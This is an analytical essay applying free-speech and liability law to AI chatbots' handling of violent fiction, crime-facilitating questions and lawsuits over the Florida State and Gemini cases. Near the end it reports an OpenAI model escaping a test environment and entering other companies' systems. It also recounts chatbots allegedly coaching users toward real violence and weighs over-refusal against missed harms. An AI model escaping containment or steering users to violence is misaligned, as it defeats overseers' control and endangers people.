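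The poems were a close case. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined complaints before the Court did, had sided with Turkey by twenty-six votes to six. Voorhoof (1999), in *Thirteen Judgments on Freedom of Expression and Information*, reports that the Court decided thirteen Turkish cases that day and found violations in eleven. Kamil Tekin Sürek lost one of the other two cases, which concerned prose letters in a news publication. One of the letters named people.

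The argument that poetry reaches only a small audience does not apply to AI. Karataş needed a publisher and readers willing to buy poetry, but a user can post a chatbot's poem to thousands of people within a minute, or have another program set it to music. A company therefore has little reason to consider a call to violence safer because it is written as a poem.

The novelist Mathieu Lindon lost his case because of what he had written about a real politician. His novel *Jean-Marie Le Pen on Trial* (1998) is about an invented murder trial. According to JURIST's *Europe rights court upholds defamation conviction of French author* (2007), it draws on two real murders by supporters of Le Pen's far-right party, the Front National, and suggests that Le Pen bore responsibility for them. French courts convicted Lindon of defamation, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in *Lindon,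 Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France* (2007). The Human Rights Law Centre's *To What Extent is it Acceptable to Limit Freedom of Expression* describes the fictional trial as a "vector for direct criticism" of Le Pen.

Four judges dissented in *Lindon, Otchakovsky-Laurens and July v. France* (Rozakis, Bratza and colleagues, 2007), pointing out that the number of supposedly defamatory passages had shrunk as the case went on. Le Pen's side complained of six, and the first French court accepted only four. If French judges with months to read one novel could not agree on which lines defamed him, a model reading a single request will sometimes get this wrong too.

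### What the judges looked for

Courts use roughly four signals to distinguish depicting violence from urging or threatening it: who speaks within the work, whether the target is a real person, where the work appears, and what the audience is encouraged to do.

| Case | Who speaks | Real target | Where it appeared | What it asks of the audience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brown* | Characters, some controlled by the player | Not required by the law | Games sold in shops | To play | Law struck down |
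| *McCollum* | A singer, often to "you" | None | Records | No concrete act at a set time | Protected |
| *Watters* | Players in character | None | Game booklets | To pretend | Maker not liable |
| *Knox* | A rapper under a stage name | Two police witnesses | YouTube and Facebook | Nothing, but the officers had reason to be afraid | Convictions upheld |
| *Karataş* | A poet and the rebels he quotes | The Turkish state | A book of poems | Taken literally, to fight and die | Violation of Article 10 |
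| *Lindon* | Characters in a novel | Jean-Marie Le Pen | A novel | To hold Le Pen responsible for murders | Conviction upheld |

Knox and Lindon, the two artists who lost, had both attacked real, identifiable people. The offences partly explain this, since a threat or a libel always has a particular victim. None of these artists lost because a court found that their work had incited its audience to violence.

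The identity of the speaker within the work mattered surprisingly little by itself. Neither Knox's stage name nor Lindon's use of a novel protected them from liability. The speaker's identity is still useful evidence when the other signals support the same conclusion, as they do for most stories about invented people.

### Four requests to a chatbot

Suppose a novelist asks a model for a speech in which the warlord of an invented city orders his soldiers to burn the river district. The warlord is speaking to other characters, everyone in the scene is fictional, and the reader only has to follow the story and perhaps feel uncomfortable at being half persuaded. The model should write this speech and write it well, without making the warlord acknowledge the other side's point of view, because that would ruin the scene.

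A history teacher might ask for a recruitment leaflet that a fascist party could have handed out in 1934, so that pupils can analyse its methods. A leaflet is much closer in form to advocacy than fiction is, because it has no story around it and tells the reader directly to join. The date makes the request safer, since nobody can join a party that no longer exists. But Karataş's poems show that a historical subject can be tied to a current cause. The rebellions had ended by 1938, yet one poem honoured men linked to the founding of the PKK, which was fighting the Turkish army when the book came out. If the teacher asks for a leaflet for a group that still recruits, the model could explain the group's methods and quote short extracts instead of writing a ready-to-print leaflet.

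A user might ask for a satire in which a living prime minister is crushed by the enormous statue he commissioned of himself. A real target calls for some care, but American courts protected even the protester in *Watts* who joked about having the president in his rifle sights. Knox got into trouble over details such as his targets' shifts and homes, which the statue joke doesn't need. If the user asks to replace the statue with a gunman on the route of next Tuesday's parade, the added details help an attacker more than the satire. A model should also watch for accusations, because a satirist who suggests that the prime minister really ordered a murder could face a claim like Le Pen's, even if everyone understands that the statue is a joke.

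Suppose a user wants a thriller scene in which a chemist makes a poison. The chemist has no name, motive or dialogue, but the user wants every step to be correct. The signals courts look for all favour the request, because the people are invented, there is no real target, and nobody is urging anyone to do anything. The model should still refuse to supply the method. It can write the chemist's fear and the mistake that gives him away, and leave out the working procedure. Readers of a thriller rarely check the chemistry, so the story would lose very little.

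### Endorsement and usefulness

A story can show that its author doesn't endorse the violence in it, but putting instructions in a story doesn't make them any less useful, just as a bread recipe works as well in a novel as in a cookbook.

Tone describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after eating a poisonous mushroom that an encyclopedia of mushrooms had described as safe. The court refused to hold the publisher liable for the ideas in its book. The two would have been just as ill if they had trusted the same description in a detective story. The law on dangerous instructions therefore needs different tests, and courts have occasionally allowed claims over a crime manual that they would never allow over a song.

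A company can have its model ask two questions about a violent passage. The first is whether a reasonable reader would think the author means it, and the second is whether the passage would still help someone carry out an attack if it were taken out of the story. The fictional frame helps answer only the first. The chemist's method would clearly still work outside the story, and that should decide the matter. The statue joke would not help a real assassin, because killing someone with his own monument isn't a usable plan.

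### A speech cut out of its novel

The warlord's speech is a harder case because a speech can be useful outside the story too, by persuading people. Suppose the novelist's villain lives in present-day Britain and gives a long, uninterrupted speech urging people to drive out Muslims, with no reference to the plot. A user could post it on social media unchanged, and readers would have no way of knowing that it came from a villain in a novel.

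A court would judge the finished post, but the model has to decide whether to write it, and a novelist and a propagandist may have typed the same request.

When a model writes a villain's speech, it can reduce the risk of the speech being used outside the fiction by tying it to the story. A heckler can interrupt, the villain can mention his dead brother or the strike in chapter three, and a listener can notice that he is lying. Novelists often write such scenes this way, so most would lose little if the model did too. A determined user could still delete these details and change the names, but he would have to do that editing himself.

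A company should tolerate more risk that fictional material will be reused when the material is violent rhetoric than when it is a working method. A working method may give one person an ability he lacked, whereas a violent speech still needs a speaker, an audience and people willing to act, and extremists already have plenty of speeches. In a serious novel about a modern neo-Nazi, the character also has to hate real groups. Some of his lines will be reusable, but a model that refused to write them could not portray him realistically. The company has better reason to refuse when the user seems to want campaign material, such as a speech that ends with the date of a real march.

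### When the reader takes part

California argued in *Brown* that games were different because players commit the violence on screen. Scalia replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been making choices that determined the plot since at least 1969, and that the difference in participation was "more a matter of degree than of kind". Alito compared reading about the murder in *Crime and Punishment* with playing a game in which the player decides to kill the old pawnbroker, swings the axe with his own arm and hears it land. He thought most people would experience the two differently, and that the Court should learn more before assuming otherwise.

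Alito had realistic graphics in mind, but role-play with a chatbot can involve the user deeply through words alone, because the character responds to whatever the user has just written. Osbourne's "you" was the same for everyone who bought the record, while a companion character uses "you" for one person, whose name and troubles may already be in the conversation.

Nelson noted that friends usually played Dungeons & Dragons around a table and that the rules did not require players to act out their roles physically. A friend at the table might notice if a player began to take the quest literally. Jaswant Singh Chail had nobody like that while he discussed killing the Queen with his virtual girlfriend.

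For role-play, the most useful of the courts' signals is what the audience is asked to do. A simple check is whether the user could do what the character asks by typing alone. "Take the eastern gate before dawn" is addressed to the user's character, so the user can comply by typing that he takes it, but "Drive to the warehouse tonight" may be addressed to the user himself. A father's lawsuit against Google alleges that Gemini gave his son violent "missions" tied, in words Tone quotes, to "real companies, real coordinates, and real infrastructure". If that is accurate, those missions would have failed this check.

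The check would miss some cases. The chatbot character Sewell Setzer talked to urged him to "come home". A player could do that by typing, but the phrase seems to have meant something else to a suicidal boy. A model's response also needs to depend on what the user has said about his life outside the story.

Tone defends chatbot makers by comparing chatbots to a published book and to advice from a stranger. For the second comparison, he cites a 1959 Pennsylvania case in which a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where the visitor drowned. The court held that the man owed the visitor no duty, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can decide whether to listen. This comparison works fairly well for a healthy adult who asks a chatbot about a leaking roof. It fits Setzer and Chail badly, because Setzer was fourteen, Chail was psychotic, and a companion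 chatbot is no longer much like a stranger after thousands of intimate messages.

The reasoning in *Watters* may also help AI companies less than it helped the makers of Dungeons & Dragons. A game company could not examine every buyer's state of mind, and Burnett's mother had seen no sign of trouble. Tone argues that AI developers likewise cannot track so many users and outputs. But a chatbot's maker receives every message, sometimes including plans the user has hidden from his family, and OpenAI already carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. If a user says during a fantasy quest that he has bought a real crossbow, the company has a warning that the makers of Dungeons & Dragons never had, and the model should stop playing the character and talk to him directly.

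### Counting both mistakes

A model can refuse to write a harmless violent story, or it can fail to recognise a harmful request because it comes with a plot. The same two mistakes occur in role-play, where a model that broke character at every fight would be useless and one that never did so could be dangerous. A company needs to measure the two mistakes separately.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests for violent fiction, of which 9,990 are harmless and ten are attempts to obtain a working method. On a lenient setting, it refuses 1% of the harmless requests, or about 100, and fulfils three of the ten harmful ones. It handles nearly 99% of all requests correctly, even though it misses almost a third of the harmful ones. On a strict setting, it refuses 10% of the harmless requests, or 999, and fulfils only one harmful one. The strict setting therefore stops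 two more harmful requests but refuses about 900 more harmless ones, or about 450 for each additional harmful request stopped.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the model would have provided. Annoying 450 novelists is justified if it prevents the model from providing a method for killing many people, but not if it only withholds a rousing speech that the user could have found in a library.

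The choice of test requests matters as much as the arithmetic. A good test would pair requests that share a plot and much of their vocabulary, such as one for a chemist's panic as the police arrive and another for the exact procedure he used to make the poison. A model that reacts to violent words will probably refuse both, and one that accepts any fictional framing will fulfil both. The test should also give credit for partial answers, because a model that describes the panic but omits the procedure helps the novelist without helping a poisoner.

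## Instructions, specificity and help with a crime

The chemist's method in the thriller would be dangerous even though nobody in the story urges the reader to use it. Incitement law barely applies to such material, because *Brandenburg* is about speakers who push an audience towards lawbreaking, and someone who answers a question in a flat tone does not do that. Information that helps someone commit a crime is instructional speech, whether or not it urges the crime.

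Much of AI companies' concern about violent users is about this kind of help. An attacker who has already decided to act doesn't need encouragement, but he may need to learn how something works or where someone will be. American law covers such help under several separate doctrines, and lawyers in Florida are now arguing about how they apply to ChatGPT.

### Speech that forms part of a crime

In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), a union of ice pedlars in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it agree not to sell to non-union pedlars. Missouri law made such an agreement a crime. The union argued that its pickets were only publicising the facts of a labour dispute, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the picketing. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a state may forbid a course of conduct even if people carry it out partly through words. Under the same principle,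 people who plan a bank robbery together cannot defend their discussion as free speech.

A legislature could easily abuse the principle by banning some kind of speech and then arguing that the speech is part of the crime of breaking the ban. The law professor Eugene Volokh has therefore argued that the speech must contribute to some other crime.

*United States v. Williams* (2008) involved a man who offered images of child sexual abuse in an internet chat room. Antonin Scalia, writing for seven justices, held that the First Amendment does not protect offers or requests to take part in an illegal transaction. He distinguished these from abstract advocacy, so a person may argue that a crime should be legal but may not offer to commit it.

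Helaman Hansen falsely told hundreds of noncitizens that they could become Americans if an adult citizen adopted them, and took nearly $2 million from them. Prosecutors charged him under a law against "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration. Read literally, those words might cover a grandmother who tells her grandson she hopes he will stay. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for seven justices, upheld the law by reading it as a ban on soliciting or facilitating particular unlawful acts. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor dissented because they thought the majority had rewritten the law.

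Solicitation means intentionally encouraging someone to commit a particular crime. Aiding and abetting means helping someone while intending to further their crime. Neither requires the crime to be imminent. A man who tries in January to hire a killer for June is guilty of solicitation, even if the killer refuses.

These doctrines apply well to many users. If someone asks a model to draft a message offering money for a murder, the model can judge the draft as if the user had already sent it. The doctrines apply poorly to the model's own answers, because both require an intention to bring about the crime.

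### A murder manual and a classified advertisement

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that a small company, Paladin Enterprises, sold by mail, and he had followed many of its instructions.

The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. For the purposes of its motion, the company conceded that it had intended murderers to use the book, but argued that *Brandenburg* protected it anyway. The trial judge agreed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed that ruling and allowed the case to go to trial. The appeals judges regarded the book as practical assistance with hardly any use except murder, and saw no reason to apply the *Brandenburg* test, which was designed for advocacy.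 Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

The concession makes *Rice* a doubtful precedent against AI companies, because none would admit to wanting murderers as customers. The judges also warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely foresaw, or even knew, that somebody could misuse its information.

Liability in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992) rested on negligence rather than intent. The magazine had printed an advertisement headed "Gun for hire", in which a mercenary promised discretion and said he would consider all jobs. A businessman hired him to arrange the murder of his partner, Richard Braun. The appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against the magazine and a reduced award of more than $4 million to Braun's sons. It held that a publisher did not have to investigate its advertisers, and was liable only if the advertisement on its face would warn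 a reasonable publisher of a clear and unreasonable danger. Another appeals court had ruled for the same magazine in 1989 over a vaguer notice, in which former marines offered themselves for "high risk assignments".

The limit in *Braun* is promising for chatbots because a company does not have to find out who its users are to notice a danger that is plain from the conversation. How much of the conversation counts as its "face" is less clear, since a magazine notice is a single text, while a user may have been writing to a chatbot for a year.

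### The same information for a different listener

Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a federal law of 1999, liability for sharing information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction can depend on who receives it. It is a crime to teach or distribute this information intending that someone will use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give it to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is twenty years.

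A chemistry teacher who explains to a class why certain compounds are unstable therefore commits no crime under this law. But she may well commit one if a pupil tells her he plans to blow up the town hall and she then teaches him the subject privately, even if she hopes he will fail.

Volokh reached a similar conclusion about crime-facilitating speech in general. In his 2005 article of that name, he pointed out that most such speech also has lawful uses. A detective novel and a newspaper report on how burglars defeat an alarm help burglars, but they also help people who want to buy a better one. He distrusted tests based on a publisher's intent, because two authors can publish the same facts with different motives and juries will often guess wrongly about which author is which. He would protect crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions:

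- The speaker tells one person or a few people, knowing that they are likely to use the information for a crime.
- The speech has almost no lawful value.
- The harm could be extraordinarily serious, on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if the speech also has lawful uses.

Volokh's exceptions, though written long before ChatGPT, translate into a content policy better than *Brandenburg* does. The last exception supports refusing to give anyone a method for mass killing, whatever their purpose. The exception for a few known listeners matters more for ordinary violence, because every chatbot answer goes to one person, who may have just explained why they want it.

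### Mushrooms and a nightclub

Two lines of cases limit families' use of these ideas in claims for damages. The mushroom case discussed earlier, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), is the leading authority on books that turn out to be dangerous. Under the court's reasoning, a buyer can sue over a defective product if a book's binding explodes, but not if the buyer is harmed by following the book's ideas, because product liability law is "geared to the tangible world". The court also refused to make the publisher check the author's facts.

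*Winter* is less helpful to AI companies than it first looks. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the *Winter* judges accepted this because a pilot uses a chart much as he uses a compass. They added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. A chatbot that writes an essay on mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, but one that tells a user whether to eat the mushroom in a photograph seems closer to the chart.

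In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding terrorism. The group had used the companies' services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, not the First Amendment, and held that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and failed to remove it. Tone argues that an AI developer accused of not doing enough to prevent harm is in the same position.

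That is only partly right, because Twitter's computers sorted and recommended posts that terrorists had written, whereas a chatbot composes an answer for the person who asked. The answer is an act of some kind, even if nobody at the company chose it. But under *Taamneh*, the plaintiffs still have to show that someone participated consciously.

### A scale of specificity

Specificity is how precisely words identify a target, time, place or method, and it works best as a scale. The invented answers below all concern arson, and their descriptions leave out anything an arsonist could use.

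| Level | What the answer contains | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| General fact | Paper burns easily, so paper warehouses need sprinklers | Nothing in particular |
| Fact about a real place | The Mill Street warehouse closes at six | Place and time |
| Working method | Directions for burning down a large building | Method |
| Fitted plan | Directions adapted to the Mill Street warehouse, its guard and its sprinklers | Place, time and method |

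*Hit Man* was a working method because it gave instructions for murder but named no victim. Jamal Knox's song named two police officers and referred to their shifts, but gave no instructions. Tone suggests that courts might treat a guide telling Islamic State how to blow up one specific building in Washington differently from *The Anarchist Cookbook*. Such a guide would be a fitted plan because its instructions are for a particular target.

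The scale shows how much lawful use remains at each level. Millions of people have a reason to ask when a building closes, but almost nobody has a lawful reason to ask for a plan to get past its guard and burn it down. The exception is the building's own security staff, whose identity a company can verify. A higher level is not always more dangerous, since a working method for a weapon that could kill thousands is far worse than a detailed plan to throw a pie at the mayor. The two middle levels could also swap places, because whether a time or a method is more useful depends on which one the attacker lacks.

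A model can assess how specific its own answer is, so this condition is easier to apply than imminence or likelihood. But the facts that help an attacker most may be at the second level, where nearly everyone who asks is harmless.

### What Joshi alleges

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested a student, Phoenix Ikner. Ikner has pleaded not guilty to murder, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Vandana Joshi, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the men killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court on 10 May 2026.

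Her *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. Much of what she describes is ordinary. Over several months and hundreds of chats, ChatGPT allegedly helped Ikner with homework, exercise, clothes and dating. He told it he was lonely and depressed, and it advised him to see a therapist. They also discussed Nazism, terrorism and several earlier school shootings, including one at his university.

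Other exchanges related more directly to the attack. Joshi alleges that Ikner uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and that ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. He asked how many victims a school shooting needed to make national news, and it gave him rough numbers. He also asked when the student union was busiest, and its answer was weekday lunchtimes. On the day of the shooting, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at Florida State, and ChatGPT described the news coverage and vigils. He then asked what would happen to the shooter, and it described the legal process. Joshi says he used it again in his car, minutes before the attack, to learn how to load a shotgun.

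None of these answers urges anything, so an incitement claim would probably fail. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and helped persuade him that change can require violence, but the answers about the student union and the news are matter-of-fact and informative. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, lists Joshi's claims as negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

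Joshi argues that any thinking person would have concluded from the whole series of conversations that Ikner was planning an attack. She says ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" or was never designed to. She blames the design for keeping users talking when, in her view, it should have refused or challenged them, and says the system should have passed the conversations to a human reviewer.

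Joshi also argues that OpenAI cannot rely on Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for information that other people provide, because ChatGPT creates its own answers. This seems right for advice that the model composes, though OpenAI might have a better argument where the model only repeats a web page.

Two facts in her own account weaken the claim that the answers caused the deaths. She says the shotgun did not fire and Ikner went back to his car for a handgun, so the help he allegedly got minutes before the attack concerned a weapon that hurt nobody. He was also a student at the university, so he presumably already knew when its student union was crowded. Her claim that the questions revealed a plan is stronger.

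### Public facts and a plan nobody announced

OpenAI calls the shooting a terrible crime and denies responsibility. According to Martin's report, its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly" in public sources. Brown makes the same argument at greater length. A question about a gun could come from curiosity or an interest in hunting or self-defence, and someone who is afraid of school shootings might well ask what would follow one at her own university. Brown thinks that a motivated criminal would look elsewhere if refused.

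The fact that information is public is a good reason to give it to a stranger, but a much weaker reason to give it to someone who has announced a crime. If a man carrying an axe asks his neighbour where the mayor lives, the neighbour can't excuse answering by pointing out that the address is in the phone book. OpenAI's defence is therefore strong only if Ikner was more like the stranger. In Joshi's account of the exchanges about the student union and the aftermath of a shooting, Ikner asked questions and did not say what he intended.

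Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken a harder line than Joshi. In April 2026 he opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT aided the shooting, and said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". This is doubtful, because accomplices have to intend to help. A librarian who answered the same questions over several months without realising what they were for would not be an accomplice. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats and on reporting crimes. Those documents could show what the company's employees understood about the danger in general, but they are much less likely to show that anyone there wanted a shooting.

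In June, the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the suit accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters. *Taamneh* is a serious obstacle to an aiding-and-abetting claim, but Joshi's negligence claim avoids it.

### The First Amendment dispute

In the autumn, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Joshi's case. Law360 reports that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. In October, Joshi told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct. The same month, OpenAI moved to dismiss three suits over the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It argued that chatbots are not liable for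 the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Those motions were still pending in late October.

Joshi argues that ChatGPT is a product because OpenAI calls it one on its own website and sells identical copies to the public, each with an icon that the user taps. This shows that the app is a product, but not that a sentence about lunchtime crowds is one, which is the distinction in *Winter*.

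Tone describes a recent Netflix case that the court may also have to consider. A family blamed their daughter's suicide on a drama series and tried to avoid *Winter* by attacking the algorithm that had recommended the series to her. The judge rejected this because "without the content, there would be no claim". The same could be said of ChatGPT's answers to Ikner. But Joshi can cite Judge Anne Conway's 2025 refusal to dismiss the suit against Character.AI on First Amendment grounds, though that ruling does not bind another court. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises the ruling.

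The claim that OpenAI should have had someone review the chats may withstand the Netflix objection better than the other claims. It rests on what Ikner typed, and a court could require a company to look for danger in its users' messages without telling it what its model may write. But American law seldom makes one person responsible for preventing another's crime, so the claim may fail for reasons unrelated to speech. Suits over a 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, raise the same difficulty.

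### The missions in the Gemini suit

The father suing Google alleges that Gemini coached his son through the violent missions, which were tied to real places, and that the missions ended with his son's suicide. Google's reply about crisis-line referrals addresses the suicide more than the missions.

If the allegations in the Gemini case are accurate, the missions belong near the top of the scale of specificity, and the chatbot supplied the details. It chose the target, whereas Ikner chose his own and asked for facts about it. A person who sent a vulnerable man to a real place to commit violence would be guilty of solicitation if he intended the violence to happen, no matter how far off the date was.

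The defences that work for OpenAI in Florida would be much weaker here. Google cannot say that the answers were neutral public facts, because a location is no longer neutral once it is part of an order to attack. It also cannot say that only the user's private thoughts connected the information to violence, since the connection was in the output. A check on the output alone could have caught it. Google could still argue that nobody at the company intended the missions, which would probably defeat a criminal charge but not a negligence claim.

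### Collaborator or reference book

Tone cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and he worries about their combined effect on what people can ask. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that an award of damages is a form of state regulation. An Alabama jury had awarded an official $500,000 over errors in an advertisement, and the Court wanted to leave "breathing space" for honest mistakes. Tone thinks AI companies need that space more than newspapers do, because a developer can't review every sentence before it is published, as an editor can. A developer who fears liability will therefore block whole subjects. Medicine, cleaning chemicals and roof repairs would be among the first, because bad advice about them hurts people.

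His second argument is about foreseeability. The publisher of a guide to blowing up a named building knows what the guide is for, while the developer of a model that can answer questions on any subject has far less reason to expect that use, even if a user can extract the same information from the model. Tone accepts that repeated warnings about a model might make the harm more foreseeable, but he denies that this should be enough to create a duty.

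The plaintiffs reply that the comparison with a publisher leaves out what happens in a chat. Tone concedes part of this. He imagines that you tell a stranger you plan to rob a particular bank, and the stranger coaches you and recommends a place to hide the money. The First Amendment would not protect the stranger, because his words have become part of the robbery.

The disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. A chatbot's maker has a record of the whole conversation with a user, which a publisher doesn't have with a reader. But a record on a server is not the same as an employee's knowledge, and *Taamneh* and 842(p) are both about people who know what they are doing. If courts require a human to have known, a company's chatbot can coach any number of bank robbers without making the company liable. Treating everything on the server as knowledge would mean the company knows whatever hundreds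 of millions of people have told its chatbot, and it could be liable for failing to piece any of that together.

A sensible rule would depend on what the user has disclosed. If he has stated a violent purpose and the model keeps helping, the model is doing what the stranger did, and FIRE's comparison with a reference book no longer works. Requiring developers to prevent this would burden the public very little, because people with innocent questions rarely state a violent purpose. Tone's argument is much stronger if the purpose appears only from a pattern of innocent questions, since a duty to detect such patterns would give companies a reason to treat every odd combination of questions as a plot. On the facts Joshi has set out, her case is mostly of this second kind, and the plaintiffs' theory fits the Gemini suit better.

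AI agents may make the argument simpler, because an agent that books a van for an attack has done more than describe how to book one. Tone accepts that ordinary liability law can apply when an agent damages or breaks into something, as an OpenAI model did when it escaped a test environment and entered other companies' systems.

### Harmless answers that add up

A series of questions and answers can build a capability, as when a user asks about each step of a dangerous process in a separate chat and assembles the method himself. It can also reveal a purpose, as Joshi says happened with Ikner. Ikner's questions did not add up to a technique he could not have managed without help, but they may have shown what he was planning.

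A model has to judge each new answer together with its earlier ones to avoid giving a user a capability piece by piece. It should refuse to supply the last missing step of a method, just as it would refuse to supply the whole method. A determined user can get around this by putting each question to a different company's chatbot, so that no company sees more than a fragment.

A purpose builds up by probability. Assume, with invented figures, that one user in 10 million is planning to attack a university. An attacker is 20 times as likely as anyone else to ask when the student union is busy, 10 times as likely to ask how a gun in a photograph works, and 50 times as likely to ask what makes a shooting national news. He is also 50 times as likely to ask what would follow a shooting at his own university. If the questions are independent, the odds multiply:

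1/10,000,000 × 20 × 10 × 50 × 50 = 1/20

With one attacker for every 20 innocent users, the chance that a given user is an attacker is 1 in 21. No single question would have raised that chance above 1 in 200,000.

However, the questions are not fully independent. A student who is frightened of shootings may well ask about both the news coverage and the aftermath, so once she has asked one, the other is weaker evidence. If the last factor is 5 instead of 50, the chance falls to about 1 in 200. Hindsight also distorts the result. Ikner asked about his homework and his hair too, and anyone who picks four alarming questions out of hundreds of chats will get a large number.

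Brown also raises a practical objection. The questions may have come in separate sessions, and nobody has shown that ChatGPT had access to the earlier ones when it answered the later ones. Joshi points out that it once recalled that Ikner had become a Christian, but this doesn't prove that it also remembered the guns. OpenAI has since introduced safety summaries that carry warning signs from one conversation to another, so the company evidently thinks ChatGPT can connect them at least some of the time. A future defendant will find it harder to argue that making those connections was impossible.

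A 1 in 200 chance would be far too low to justify accusing anyone, but a model can respond without accusing the user. It can decline to say when the building is crowded, mention the earlier questions and ask what is going on. If the user is the frightened student, she loses one fact that she can find on the university's website, and she may be glad that the model noticed. This won't help if the user asks about the crowds first, because the model will answer before there is anything to notice.

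Developers can test for this by giving a model the same final question after different conversations. In one version the user has been organising a bake sale in the student union, and in another he has been asking about guns and past massacres. A model that answers both identically or refuses both is ignoring the context. A third version would be the hardest to get right, with a student journalist who has asked about the same massacres for an article and now wants to know when she can find the most people to interview.

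## How company rules use these ideas, and how well models apply them

AI companies write their own rules for what a model should do when, for example, a user asks a run of alarming questions, and they keep only some of the conditions that courts use. Their rules on what a model may write almost entirely omit imminence, which American courts require for incitement. Models also apply written rules unevenly and have particular trouble with distinctions that legal tests depend on.

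### OpenAI's two rulebooks

OpenAI's usage policies cover what customers may do, and its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI lists threats, intimidation, terrorism, violence and weapons development among the uses it may prohibit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines. The rules described below are from the October 2025 version.

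In that version, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to give "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property. The rule limits specificity, so a model may explain in general terms what an illegal drug contains and why it is dangerous, but may not give quantities, temperatures or timings. The user's intent does not matter, and OpenAI rules out exceptions for informational or historical questions, so the model must also refuse a thriller writer who wants the real procedure.

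OpenAI makes one exception, for text the user already has. If a user pastes in a dangerous document, the model may translate, summarise or classify it, as long as it adds nothing and corrects no mistakes. OpenAI reasons that this adds very little risk, because the user has the content and other tools could do the same job. This is an argument about likelihood, in the sense of added risk. The argument works well for a content moderator who needs a summary, but less well for someone who needs a translation to read a weapons manual.

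The extremism rule forbids a model to write anything that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence", though it may discuss them factually or critically. It should refuse to write a pamphlet persuading young people to join Islamic State, even with a disclaimer. If a user asks for an example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, the model can quote one, provided it labels the quotation as propaganda and explains the harm. The rule is closer to the French offence of *apologie* than to *Brandenburg*, because praise alone violates it.

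Much then depends on how the model interprets the word "extremist". Nelson Mandela's African National Congress took up arms against apartheid in 1961, and the South African government treated it as a terrorist organisation. A speech praising that decision praises political violence, but few people today would call the movement's aims extremist. The model has to make a political judgment about whether they are.

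### The October 2026 limits on past attacks

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that departs much further from any incitement test. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them. It will not reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how he got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. The limits apply even to details available elsewhere online, and "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

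Incitement law covers words that push people towards future violence, while these company limits cover accurate statements about past violence, whether or not anyone urges or intends more. The nearest legal idea is Eugene Volokh's category of crime-facilitating speech, but he would protect most speech that also has lawful uses, and accounts of past attacks have many such uses.

The limits make more sense as a response to cases like the Florida State shooting, because they don't depend on detecting a violent purpose. Phoenix Ikner allegedly asked how many victims make national news, and a rule that required evidence of a violent purpose would have missed that question.

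OpenAI had defended its answers to Ikner by saying the information was publicly available, which makes no difference under the new limits. That defense is compatible with the new limits, because a company can set itself a stricter rule than the law requires, but lawyers for the victims' families will probably mention the change.

The rule hampers public debate. New Zealand banned most semi-automatic weapons within a month of the 2019 attack on two Christchurch mosques. To judge whether the ban was sensible, citizens need to know which guns the murderer used and how he obtained them, but ChatGPT is supposed to leave out those details. The limit on comparing death tolls is easier to defend, since few people need a ranking of massacres and a would-be killer may treat one as a scoreboard. OpenAI could have blocked rankings and tactical reconstructions while letting the model give the facts that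 legislators argued about.

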